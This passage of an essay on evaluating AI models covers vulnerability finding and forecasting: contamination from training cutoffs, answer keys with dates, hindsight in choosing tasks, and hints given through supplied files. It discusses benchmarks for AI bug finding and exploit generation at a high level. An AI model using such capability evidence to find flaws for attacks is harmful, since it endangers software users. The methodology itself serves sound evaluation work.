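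Paramitha and colleagues also expected each model to improve from year to year as its training data grew. They tested for a trend in the second score for each combination of model, data set and measure, and only one of the 40 tests showed a significant improvement. They conclude that most of the models are not really learning. That conclusion is too strong for this evidence, because the series are short, and Poppler had new flaws to test on in only five years, one of which supplied a single item. Three of the four data sets also come from Big-Vul, where Croft and colleagues found almost half of the sampled "vulnerable" labels to be wrong. Paramitha and colleagues reply that wrong labels affect all their tests equally. This is a fair defence of the comparison between the two scores, but random errors also make a real trend harder to detect.

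In another experiment, Paramitha and colleagues expanded the first test with code that was labelled clean that year but found to be vulnerable the next. The models flagged most of this code as vulnerable. Their precision dropped because these flags were false alarms under that year's labels, although they were correct under the next year's.

### Answer keys with dates

Paramitha and colleagues left out large language models because nobody can remove what a trained model has already learned. But evaluators of such models control the answer key, which goes out of date just as the labels in a defect data set do.

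Every answer key should therefore state when it was last checked against the public record. Files without a recorded bug should be labeled something like "no known bug as of 1 December 2026" rather than "clean". The date matters more now than a few years ago. Lbath and colleagues report that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, and that severe bugs at least ten years old were reported several times more often than before. A file with no known bug in a 2025 key may well have one today.

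Repaired code is a safer example of clean code, but it may still contain flaws. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% did not fully remove the flaw. If a system reports a problem in the repaired version, the evaluator should check the report before counting it as a false alarm.

The rules for what enters the record can also change. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues note in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* that the Linux kernel project gained the authority to assign its own CVE numbers in 2024. If an answer key for the kernel spans that change, the number of flaws per year may partly reflect who assigned the CVE numbers.

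All this affects how an evaluator should treat a finding that matches nothing in the key. It may be a false alarm, or a real bug that nobody has recorded yet, as with the warning about the decoder in February 2022. Unless someone has examined it and found it wrong, it should count as unresolved. This matters most when a system searches a whole project. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) found that vulnerability detectors with published scores of up to 99% did much worse on entire codebases than on the code in fixing commits. Some of the extra alarms in such a test may be correct, and a key that lists only recorded flaws cannot show how many. (Real flaws are also rare in a whole codebase, which lowers precision for a separate reason.)

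### Rescoring when the record changes

Suppose a model examines a project and reports 20 bugs. The answer key, dated January 2026, lists 30 bugs, and 12 of the reports match. By December, people have recorded six more bugs in the same code, three of which the model had reported. The maintainers have also withdrawn one of the 12 matching entries after deciding that it was not a bug.

| | Key of January 2026 | Key of December 2026 |
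|---|---|---|
| Bugs in the key | 30 | 35 |
| Reports that match | 12 | 14 |
| Precision | 60% | 70% |
| Recall | 40% | 40% |

The model's answers are the same in both columns. Precision rose because three reports that had looked like false alarms turned out to be real bugs, while recall is unchanged because the answer key also grew. Of the six reports that match nothing in the December key, one describes the bug that the maintainers withdrew. The other five are unresolved, so precision will not fall below 70% unless the maintainers withdraw more bugs.

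An evaluator can rescore in this way only with some preparation:

1. Save the full output of every run, with its date, and not just the score.
2. Give each version of the key a date, and keep the old versions unchanged.
3. When an entry changes, record the reason, such as a new bug, a withdrawn one, a corrected location or an incomplete fix.
4. Rescore every system in the comparison against the new key.
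5. Publish the new scores beside the old ones, with the date of each key.

If an older system's output no longer exists, the evaluator can compare that system with the others only on the old key. A score of 70% on the December key does not show that a system is better than one that scored 60% on the January key.

The evaluator should also check unmatched reports equally for all systems. Suppose a second model also matched 12 bugs in January and had eight unmatched reports. If the evaluator asks the maintainers to examine only the first model's reports, the new key will include that model's discoveries and none of the second's. The first model will seem better even if the second found just as many new bugs. The evaluator can avoid this with a reasonable amount of work by sending the maintainers a random sample of each system's unmatched reports, without saying which system produced them.

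The three reports that people later confirmed deserve a separate line in the results. If nobody had publicly described those bugs when the model responded, these reports are a small prospective test.

Forecasting questions need the same care, because official figures change. A statistical office may first announce that an economy shrank in the last quarter, then revise this to slight growth some months later. The question writer should name the publication that settles the question. If the question is about the first estimate, the revision should not change anyone's score. If it is about whether the economy really shrank, the evaluator should give the date of the figures used and rescore all the forecasts when new figures appear.

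## Dating the bug, the event and the model

To split tasks by time, an evaluator compares a date for each task with a date for the model. Both have several dates, often months apart, and the wrong pair can make a bug look safe when the model trained on its fix. The following procedure sorts every task into "before", "uncertain" or "after", separately for each model:

1. List the dates in the task's history and find the earliest one on which the public could have learned the answer.
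2. List the model's exact version, its stated training cutoff and its release date, and save any system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives ahead of the user's question).
3. Put the task in "before" if the answer was public by the stated cutoff. The model may have trained on it.
4. Put the task in "after" if the answer became public only after the model's release. For a forecast, the as-of date must also be later than the release.
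5. Put everything else in "uncertain". That includes tasks whose answer appeared in the cutoff month, if the developer states only a month.
6. Settle the groups before anyone sees a score, and publish the dates with the results.

### The dates of a bug

A developer introduces a bug by adding faulty code. Later someone commits a fix, the project publishes an advisory (an official notice of the flaw, usually with its CVE identifier), and researchers may explain the details in a public write-up.

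The as-of date cannot be earlier than the date the bug was introduced, because nobody can find a bug in code that does not exist yet. Training on the faulty code does not give away the answer, since the model sees only what any reviewer could have read at the time. Seeing any one of the fix, the advisory or the write-up does reveal the flaw, so the earliest public trace of the answer determines the group.

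In open-source projects, that trace is usually the fix. Researchers and maintainers tend to discuss a flaw privately and publish the advisory once users can install the fix. Gatti Pinheiro, whose benchmark CVE-Bench tests whether AI agents can fix known flaws, warns in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) that a fix may come months or years before its CVE. A public bug report, or a fix for the same flaw in a related project, can appear even earlier.

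The version-control system Git stores when the author wrote a change and when someone committed it, but not when the change reached the public repository. A fix that developers prepared in private may therefore carry a date several weeks before it became public. An evaluator who uses that date will discard a few usable tasks, but that is better than keeping a contaminated one. Closed-source software has no public commits, so the earliest public trace is normally the advisory or the update that contains the fix.

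A fix alone reveals less than an advisory, because the commit message may mention only a corrected length check without hinting that the mistake was a security flaw. Gatti Pinheiro thinks it unlikely that a model has seen the advisory, the faulty code and the fix together in a form that would give it the solution. That is plausible, and exposure to the fix alone may well inflate a score less. But the patch is also the evaluator's answer key, so a model that trained on it can't be treated as uninformed. An evaluator who records all the dates can later check whether scores differ between bugs with only a public fix and bugs that also have a public advisory.

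### The dates of an event

A forecasting question has an as-of date, a date when the outcome was first reported, and a date when the question formally resolved. The first reports can come well before the resolution. News organisations usually announce the winner of an election weeks before officials certify the result, and if a model's training data end between those two dates, they already include reports of who won. The evaluator should therefore compare the cutoff with the date of the first reports when deciding whether a question belongs in "before".

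A question can be "uncertain" even if its outcome came after the model's release. Suppose a question has an as-of date of 1 February and its outcome became known on 20 September, while the model has a cutoff at the end of May and a release date in August. The model's training data cannot include the outcome, but it does include four months of news that no forecaster had on 1 February. As with the recession question, such news can push a forecast toward the right answer. If the question was still open on 1 September, the evaluator can move it into "after" by changing the as-of date to that day.

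### Why a stated cutoff is no guarantee

Paleka and colleagues point out that developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to help anyone separate training data from test data. A stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, the main phase of training on broad collections of text. Developers then train the model further, for example on users' preferences between answers, and may collect this data after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues expect this later data to leak a small amount of newer information.

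Even a single developer may give several dates. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff" for the whole range of data:

| Model | Reliable knowledge | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2025 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |

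Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data. For the older Claude Sonnet 4, one Anthropic page lists knowledge as most reliable up to March 2025, but the overview gives January for reliable knowledge and March for training data. An evaluator should use the latest date on any of the developer's pages.

Other developers state no cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), a study of how well models judge their own knowledge, found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2. The release date can be used instead for such a model. Tasks whose answers appeared after the release go in "after", and all earlier ones go in "uncertain".

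Asking a model for its training cutoff is not a reliable way to find it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grok-4 answered November 2023, a year before the cutoff given by its developer, xAI. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, almost three years before the cutoff OpenAI gives.

Paleka and colleagues looked for a model that could give facts from after its stated cutoff. They tested the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose cutoff OpenAI gives as October 2023. When they asked when President Biden met President Xi in 2023, its response was that there was no public record of such a meeting. They then wrote in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, and it gave the correct date, 15 November. The meeting was not officially announced until 8 November.

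Paleka and colleagues add that they cannot confirm this as leakage. In October the press was already discussing a possible visit, and the model could have guessed the 15th as the most likely day. The example is therefore weak evidence that the training data ran past October. A one-line change to the prompt reversed the model's denial of knowledge, which is better evidence that such denials are unreliable.

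Outside measurements have the same difficulty. Pęzik and colleagues asked many models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find the dates when answer quality dropped. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop came on 29 October 2023, which matches the stated cutoff. But the model declined to answer 99% of the questions about later events. It would have done the same if OpenAI had trained it on some later text and also trained it to decline such questions.

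A measured drop can also come much too early. For gpt-oss-120b it came in September 2023, although Pęzik and colleagues give OpenAI's stated cutoff as July 2024. They conclude that the model's reliable knowledge ends in 2023. That may be right, but a model with incomplete knowledge of spring 2024 may still have trained on a particular patch from that period. An evaluator should therefore use measurements only to move the cutoff later than the stated date.

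Knowledge can also fade gradually. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits a curve to the model's scores with a high level, a decline and a low level, and reports both the last month before the decline and the first month at the low level. The later month is the safer cutoff to use when dating tasks. The paper also fits separate curves for four kinds of financial information, because a model's knowledge of one kind may end earlier than its knowledge of another. A cutoff measured on news or finance may likewise be wrong for code, which developers may have collected at a different time.

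### A buffer or the release date

A model cannot have trained on text written after its release. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the release date as a strict upper bound on the cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues trust this bound fully only for models with downloadable weights, because a company could change a model it runs on its own servers. Paleka and colleagues reply in effect that most companies keep the weights of a given version fixed. Anthropic, for instance, describes every model ID as a pinned snapshot. Evaluators should therefore record the full version name and use that version's release date, which may be months after the model family first appeared.

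A system prompt can undermine this dating by giving the model facts from after its training cutoff. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt of Anthropic's Claude.ai service reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025. A company can edit such a prompt long after releasing the model. Evaluators can avoid the problem by using the developer's API with their own prompt. If they have to test the finished product, they should save its prompt where possible and treat the date of the prompt's last change as the release date.

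Instead of the release date, a benchmark can use the stated cutoff plus a buffer of some months. Paleka and colleagues consider a few months prudent, because their GPT-4o example suggests that a model's knowledge may extend that far past the stated date. The buffer is useful when a model is released long after its cutoff. For GPT-4o's August 2024 version, a three-month buffer would admit tasks from February 2024 onwards, about six months earlier than the release date allows. For Claude Sonnet 4, which has training data up to March 2025 and was released in May, the same buffer would run to the end of June, so the release date admits more tasks and is also safer. Paleka and colleagues expect such cases to become more common because cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates.

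A buffer does not protect against later training on recent material, and such training can continue until shortly before the model's release. The main result should therefore be based on tasks from after the release, if there are enough of them. Tasks that pass only the buffer can be labeled "uncertain" and scored separately.

### One bug and three models

Suppose a project publishes a fix on 14 January 2026 and the advisory on 10 March. Model A has a stated cutoff of January 2026 and is released on 20 April.

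This bug belongs in "uncertain", because the fix became public in the cutoff month and the training data may include it. An evaluator who compares the advisory with the cutoff would put the bug in "after", since the advisory came out more than a month after the cutoff. If the developer had stated 31 January as the cutoff, the bug would belong in "before". With a three-month buffer, the bug is still "uncertain", because the buffer admits only answers that became public from May onwards. Even if the project had kept the fix private until the advisory, the bug would still be "uncertain", because the developer could have used March data in the last weeks of training.

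The same bug belongs in a different group for each of these models:

| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2026 | April 2026 | Uncertain |
| B | August 2025 | December 2025 | After |
| C | May 2026 | September 2026 | Before |

When comparing A, B and C, the evaluator can use only tasks whose answers appeared after C's release in September 2026, because only those tasks are "after" for all three.

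### How recent benchmarks date their tasks

Four recent security benchmarks date a flaw by its CVE or disclosure rather than its fix. The groups they treat as safe from leakage may therefore include flaws whose patches were public before the training cutoff.

*JavaVulBench* sorts items into only two groups, "risky" if they date from before the model's cutoff and "clean" if they date from after it. In its time-ordered test set, about 12% of the items were risky for GPT-4o and 59% for Claude Sonnet 4. On a sample of 200 items, six of eight language models had a higher F1 on the clean items than on the whole sample. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 0.488 to 0.528. One model's score was the same, and DeepSeek-v3's fell from 0.302 to 0.286. If memory had helped much, most scores should have been lower on the clean items. *JavaVulBench* suggests that the risky flaws were harder, but with so few items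 the differences could also be due to chance.

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) test nine models on the stages of a penetration test, an authorised attack to find weaknesses in a system. Their twelve test systems contain 208 flaws with a CVE and 83 weaknesses without one. They compare flaws disclosed before a model's cutoff with a group that combines later CVEs and all the weaknesses without a CVE. They took the cutoff for three of the models from a third-party website.

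All nine models did better on the pre-cutoff group when gathering possible weaknesses, with 0.10 to 0.30 more overlap with the experts' lists. But all nine did worse on that group when writing attack code, with success rates 0.29 to 0.75 lower. Yang and colleagues conclude that models have no consistent advantage on older flaws and that exposure to public CVE information has a limited effect.

The mixed group makes that conclusion hard to support. For Qwen-Plus, only 11 of the group's 94 entries are CVEs from after the cutoff, so the comparison is mostly between weaknesses with and without a CVE. Models gather candidates by searching the web, where CVEs are easy to look up, and across the benchmark they identified only about 17% of the weaknesses without one. That could explain the difference in gathering even if memorization played no part. Weaknesses without a CVE may also have been public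 for years, since Yang and colleagues say that blogs and forums often describe them. Such entries need a date from their earliest write-up, and if nobody can find one, they belong in "uncertain".

Gatti Pinheiro chose recent flaws instead of sorting old ones. Of the 20 flaws in CVE-Bench, 16 became public after March 2026. The post describes all 20 as later than the cutoffs of the five models tested but doesn't list those cutoffs. The best model repaired the flaw in 30 of 60 runs. The post doesn't give separate results for flaws with early and late fixes, although this would be easy because the source database links each flaw to its fixing commit.

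### What a strict rule costs

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) handle the boundary most carefully in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. Their KEX-bench has 45 tasks based on 40 known flaws in the kernels, or cores, of Linux and Windows. If a developer states the day of a model's cutoff, a CVE from that day counts as "before". If the developer states only the month, a CVE from that month goes in neither group. They leave one model, Kimi K2.5, undated because they found no cutoff from its developer.

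Very few of the flaws date from after the models' cutoffs. Jang and colleagues tested eleven combinations of a model and an agent (the software that lets a model use tools), each in two settings. In each setting, they count 16 cases in which a combination attempted a task from after its model's cutoff, but these cases involve only three distinct flaws. Ten of the combinations can be dated. Seven of them have only one post-cutoff flaw, the same Windows flaw each time, and the other three have all three flaws. Thirteen of the 16 cases are Windows tasks, which the agents found much harder than the Linux ones.

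Jang and colleagues therefore report no success rate for the post-cutoff tasks. A pooled rate would count the same flaws repeatedly, and comparing it with the rate on older tasks would largely measure the difference between Windows and Linux. This was the right decision because three flaws are far too few to estimate a rate.

Their rule is also less strict than it looks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, they used a cutoff of February 2025, the date to which its knowledge is reliable. If they had used its training-data cutoff of July 2025, two of its three post-cutoff flaws would not have qualified. Haiku appears in two combinations, so the 16 assignments would have fallen to 12. Requiring a CVE from after the model's release would have left almost no assignments, because all 40 flaws have identifiers from 2025 or earlier and most of the models came out in 2026.

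Loosening the date rule would produce more "after" tasks, but they would be no safer from leakage. An evaluator in this position should report how many distinct flaws each group contains, keep the "uncertain" tasks as a separate result, and add newer flaws. Adding flaws to a benchmark like KEX-bench is slow because people build its tasks by hand, so the evaluator can save time by first checking the candidate flaws' dates against the models' release dates.

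## Choosing tasks without hindsight

Correct dates keep answers out of a model's training data, but evaluators can still give them away through how they choose and word the tasks. A forecasting question may reveal its outcome just by being in the test. When a task involves a bug, evaluators mostly give away its location, because they know from the patch which file was faulty.

### Questions kept because they have resolved

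Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 might choose this question because her death in 2022 settled the answer as no. Had she lived, the answer would still have been unknown in 2025, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model can therefore work out the answer from the date of the test, even if its training data doesn't mention her death.

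The test can reward a model that makes no such deduction. Suppose an evaluator collects 100 questions from early 2023, each asking whether something will happen before 2036. By January 2024, eight of the events have happened and the other 92 questions are still open. If the evaluator keeps only the eight resolved questions, every answer is yes, and a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. A careful model that gives each event a 30% chance does badly, although its forecasts may turn out to be excellent by 2036.

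Paleka and colleagues looked for such questions in published data sets. Halawi and colleagues used questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of their questions had resolved early in this way. In Tao and colleagues' data set of questions resolved by August 2024, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew they had resolved by then. The questions identified can have added at most 3.8 and 10 percentage points, respectively, to a model's accuracy, and less if the model would have answered some correctly anyway. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing such problems would lower the published results.

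Their remedy is to keep a question only if the evaluator could check every possible outcome at the time of the evaluation. Here is how the rule works for three invented questions with an as-of date of 1 March 2026, scored on 1 December 2026:

| Question | Could the evaluator confirm a yes? | Could the evaluator confirm a no? | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the bill by 30 September 2026? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
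| Will the company open a second factory before 2030? | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Will the sprint record stand until the end of 2027? | Not yet | Yes | No |

The evaluator should therefore select questions by their deadline, not their resolution date. If parliament passed the bill in April, the first question still belongs in the test, because it would have been included if the bill had failed.

Setting an earlier deadline can make some of the others usable. The evaluator in the earlier example could change "before 2036" to "before January 2024", but would have to change all 100 questions and score the 92 that now resolve to no. Changing only the eight with a known yes would bring back the original problem.

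The rule reduces the number of usable questions and favours short-range ones, because the as-of date must come after the model's training cutoff and the deadline must come before the evaluation. This often leaves a window of only a few months. Paleka and colleagues warn that success over such short periods may not carry over to longer ones.

### Questions written from later news

Some researchers get more questions by having a language model read recent news articles and write questions that someone could have asked before the events. Journalists mostly report things that happened, so the answers lean toward yes. The questions also contain details that nobody would have thought to ask about. Paleka and colleagues quote a question from a data set by Dai and colleagues about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Almost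 any forecaster would have given this a probability near zero before the event, but anyone who knows that the question came from a news article will say yes.

Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of that data set consists of questions too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective. To measure how much the wording alone reveals the answers, they also trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on the earlier questions and their answers, then tested it on the later questions without giving it any articles. The model could not have had information about those events, and they believe it only learned shortcuts in the wording.

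Their main text reports accuracies above 80% on yes-or-no questions from this data set, while the appendix reports up to 80% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. These descriptions don't quite match, but either result is far too high for a model with no information about the events. When they generated new questions with a more recent model and better instructions, the classifier still chose correctly among four options 55% of the time. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it reached 55% and 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

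Any evaluator can run this check before a test, and a high score is good reason to discard the questions. A low score is weaker evidence for keeping them, since a more capable model may find shortcuts that DeBERTa missed.

Some researchers add altered copies of the questions that resolve the other way. This balances the yes and no answers, but Paleka and colleagues found that the questions remained too specific. It would be safer to write the questions only from material published before the as-of date, such as election calendars, court schedules and company announcements, and to score all of them however they turn out. If a language model writes the questions, its training cutoff should also fall before the as-of date.

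Questions drawn from later news also miss some outcomes. Suppose a company shuts down in early 2025. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But journalists write little about a company that no longer exists, so someone who draws questions from 2025 news is unlikely to include this one. Paleka and colleagues relate this to survivorship bias, which is known from studies of investment funds. The test then consists mostly of companies that survived, and a model that ignores the risk of failure scores higher than it should. To avoid this, the evaluator can list the companies that existed on the as-of date and ask the same question about each.

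### When the evaluator supplies the file

In a bug test, the corresponding hint is the choice of file. Before the flaw was known, a reviewer would have had to choose where to look among hundreds or thousands of files. An evaluator who uses the patch to pick the file makes that choice for the model.

This makes a failure more informative and a success less so, as the results of David and Gervais illustrate. They started from the flaws in systems software that Anthropic credited to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. They kept six for which a public patch or similar evidence could serve as an answer key. (For some of the FFmpeg flaws, they inferred the link to Mythos from Anthropic's statements and the authorship of the patches.) The files they supplied, two for the FreeBSD flaw and one for each of the others, ranged from 518 to 4,461 lines. The six successes in 54 attempts were unevenly spread:

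| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD: bookkeeping of received network data | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FreeBSD: missing length check | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Linux: inconsistent settings on two linked locks | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FFmpeg: number that collides with a reserved value | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FFmpeg: miscounted remaining space | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FFmpeg: memory still in use after its release | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
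| Total | 5/18 | 1/18 | 0/18 |

The second model's name is in quotation marks because the paper is inconsistent about it. The name in the results is Claude Opus 4.7, but the identifier in the methods section is claude-opus-4-20250514, whose name and date match Claude Opus 4, a model from May 2025. It is unclear which model scored 1 out of 18, so the figure should not count as evidence about either.

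The models had another advantage that the paper does not discuss. They all received the same instructions, which listed bug patterns to look for, including collisions with reserved values, mismatched counts of remaining capacity, stale buffers and the kind of lock operation involved in the Linux flaw. These patterns are close to the answers for four of the six tasks. This would have been a serious objection if the scores had been high. But no model ever found the assigned flaw in three of those four tasks, and the hints make the low scores more convincing.

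Simecek and colleagues tested ten small models, and the best found 65 of 95 flaws. This result is harder to interpret because a high score may be due in large part to the supplied files, which totaled only about 900 lines in a typical task.

The selection of flaws is also favourable, because the test could include only flaws that AISLE's own system had found. None of the tasks uses a clean file, so the score cannot measure how often the models would report flaws in sound code. The researchers tell readers to treat the benchmark as a vendor's work, and they have published the data and raw results so that others can check their choices.

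### Is isolating the code most of the work?

Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, made a broader argument in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He isolated the code relevant to flaws in Anthropic's announcement and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. On the subtler OpenBSD flaw, one model recovered the full explanation and another recovered part of it. Fort concluded that the ability to discover flaws was already widely available, and that the system that chooses the code and checks the results matters more than the model inside it.

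The post's main limitation, which Fort acknowledges, is that the models received the faulty function directly, often with hints. He therefore calls their performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in an autonomous search. The LessWrong essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* quotes one of these hints, from the OpenBSD prompt, which asked the models to consider how certain comparisons behave when a counter wraps around. That behaviour is central to the flaw, so writing the prompt requires already understanding most of the bug.

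Semgrep used the same two flaws to compare how models did with a whole file and with a single function. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 made 32 attempts between them with the whole file. In two of these, the model reported the right function and part of the flaw's mechanism as its main finding. When given only the faulty function, the same models met that standard in all 32 attempts, although most of their explanations were still incomplete. Even the whole-file version was easier than a real search, since someone had already chosen the file.

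A reader raised another objection after giving one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function and finding that it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this with the other models and published the results two days after the original post. Six models each assessed the repaired code three times. Only one judged it safe every time, while three reported a flaw every time. Those three gave the same verdict whether or not the flaw was there, so their reports on the flawed version are weak evidence that they discovered it.

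Fort answered part of this criticism in *System Over Model*, a week after the first post. AISLE built a simple program that passes every file in a project to a cheap model and then has a model review each finding. When given the entire 1,653-line FreeBSD file, six models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 attempts and correctly ignored the repaired version in 17 of 18. AISLE then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. People and coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores and found several new bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

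This shows that a system doesn't need to know in advance which file contains the flaw if it examines every file. It must then separate real flaws from false alarms, so a fair score has to count false alarms as well as discoveries. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* also points out that the follow-up doesn't report rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw. AISLE's argument therefore holds up reasonably well for the simple FreeBSD flaw, but its evidence for the OpenBSD flaw depends on isolated code and a hint.

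Results on the OpenBSD flaw vary widely between testers. Claude Opus 4.6 missed it in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts, but The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that the company Vidoc got the model to reproduce it in all three of its attempts. A gap this large is more likely to come from the set-up or the grading than from chance. A score for a single famous bug means little without the exact code and prompt the model received.

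Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites AISLE's first result as evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos Preview is at finding them. AISLE's first result supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because the models received isolated code. The conclusion also rests on other evidence, including a scan of the heavily audited program curl in which Mythos found only one minor flaw.

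### Whole repository or named file

Epoch AI also noted in June 2026 that top scores on every benchmark for finding flaws in source code were close to the maximum. A much harder one, *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September. The model receives an entire repository and a general description of one type of weakness from CWE, a standard catalogue, and must name the files that contain a flaw. The benchmark has 500 flaws from 290 repositories. The best of 27 language models had an average F1 of 0.229 for the files it named. In 38.4% of the tasks, no model named a correct file.

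Those low scores may understate how well the models can locate mistakes. The models could run only 15 commands per task, which is very few for a large project. The answer key also includes every source file that the patch changed, three in the median task, and some of those changes may only adapt other code to the repair. If the real mistake is in one of three files and a model names only that file, its F1 is just 0.5. Even so, the benchmark is much closer to an auditor's starting position than a test that names the file.

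Naming the type of weakness is a hint too, because the evaluator takes it from the published record. ZeroDayBench, by Lau, Sloot, Raj and colleagues, shows how much such information can matter. Its 22 tasks ask a model to find and repair a serious flaw, and each task comes in five versions that give away more and more. Cyber LLM Benchmark Hub's *ZeroDayBench* (2026) lists these success rates for the version with the least information, the version that names the type of weakness and the fully guided version:

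| Model | Least information | Type of weakness | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.8% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4% | 32.9% | 76.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12.1% | 18.0% | 58.8% |

Naming the type of weakness more than doubled the success rate for two of the three models. With the least information, the models are within about two percentage points of each other, a difference that means little with 22 tasks, but with full guidance Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far ahead. The last column alone shows only which model is best at repairing a flaw that people have already explained to it.

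What an evaluator can conclude from a high score depends on what the system received:

| The system received | A high score suggests that it can |
|---|---|
| The faulty function and a hint | Explain a flaw that someone has largely found already |
| The faulty function alone | Recognise a flaw in a short piece of code |
| The faulty file | Find a flaw once someone has chosen where to look |
| The whole repository and the type of weakness | Search a project for one known kind of problem |
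| The whole repository alone | Search a project as an auditor would |

Tests that name the file are still useful because they are cheaper and help to explain failures. If a system fails on the whole repository but succeeds when given the file, its main problem is finding the right file. If it fails both ways, as most attempts by David and Gervais suggest it would on the harder flaws, better search will not help much. An evaluator who can afford it should therefore test the same flaws with and without naming the file, and report both scores. If a company wants to know whether a model could find flaws in unfamiliar software by itself, it should use the whole-repository score.

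### Matched clean code

When every file in a test contains a flaw, a system is not penalized for always reporting one. Suppose System A reports a flaw in 40 of 50 faulty files and in 38 of their 50 repaired versions, while System B reports one in 30 of the faulty files and 5 of the repaired ones. System A would rank first on a test with only the faulty files, although it can hardly tell faulty files from repaired ones.

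David and Gervais acknowledge that their test lacks matched negatives, which are clean files that otherwise resemble the faulty ones. Kimi K2 submitted 21 reports across its 18 attempts, more than either of the other models, and none identified the assigned flaw. Without clean files, there is no way to tell whether it would have submitted as many reports on sound code.

*DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) used 100 pairs of Python functions, each pair containing the versions just before and just after a security fix. A model judged each version separately, with access to the rest of the project as it stood at that point. Without the paper's method for exploring the project, three models judged both versions correctly in 19% to 26% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from coin flips. With the method, they did so in 30% to 42% of pairs, so they could tell some flawed code from its repair, but far from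 reliably.

Another model also compared the explanations with the official record. When a model correctly called a flawed function vulnerable, its explanation was wrong in 26% to 55% of cases. Including clean code in a test is therefore not enough to rule out lucky answers, and the test should also require a system to state what the flaw is.

The repaired version of a faulty file is its closest match, because little apart from the fix differs between the two. Comparing a system's results on both shows whether it responds to the flaw itself or merely to code that looks dangerous. Unrelated files from the same project help estimate how often the system raises an alarm in ordinary code. These files should resemble the faulty ones in language, length, age and function. If all the faulty files were long and handled network traffic while the clean ones were short, a system could separate them by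 length without detecting any flaws.

Repaired code may still contain other flaws, but Sun and Meng count any that a model reports as false alarms. This makes scoring simple but can penalise a correct discovery.

Priyanshu and colleagues also test each model on the repaired repository, where it should name no files. They count an attempt as correct even if the model runs out of commands and submits nothing. A model that seldom finishes would therefore score well on the repaired code, so that score is meaningful only alongside its score on the flawed code.

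### Selection rules and prompts

Evaluators who choose tasks one by one can favour a result without meaning to, for example by dropping a bug because it seems unfair after a model has missed it. Fixed rules prevent this:

1. Name the source and the period, such as every advisory that a project published between January and June 2026.
2. Write down each reason for excluding a task, and count how many tasks it removes.
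3. If too many tasks remain, draw a random sample.
4. Write the prompt before reading the answer key, or ask someone who has not read it.
5. Report every selected task, including those that no system solved.

A fixed rule can still produce an unrepresentative set of tasks. Simecek and colleagues chose projects in which AISLE had made at least five discoveries and whose flaws they could study in one common version of the code. This gave them 45 flaws in C, 26 in PHP and 24 in JavaScript. One model found all 24 JavaScript flaws, but no model found more than 28 of the 45 in C. A rule that admitted more C projects would therefore probably have lowered the overall scores. Those scores describe only the kinds of flaw the rule selects, and reporting results separately by language makes this visible.

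Survivorship bias affects bug collections too. Priyanshu and colleagues have to exclude flaws whose repository has since been deleted or made private, because nobody can download the code. Abandoned projects may well have worse code than surviving ones, so the results may not apply to them. Sun and Meng leave out fixes that add a new function or file, which probably removes some flaws that require larger design changes.

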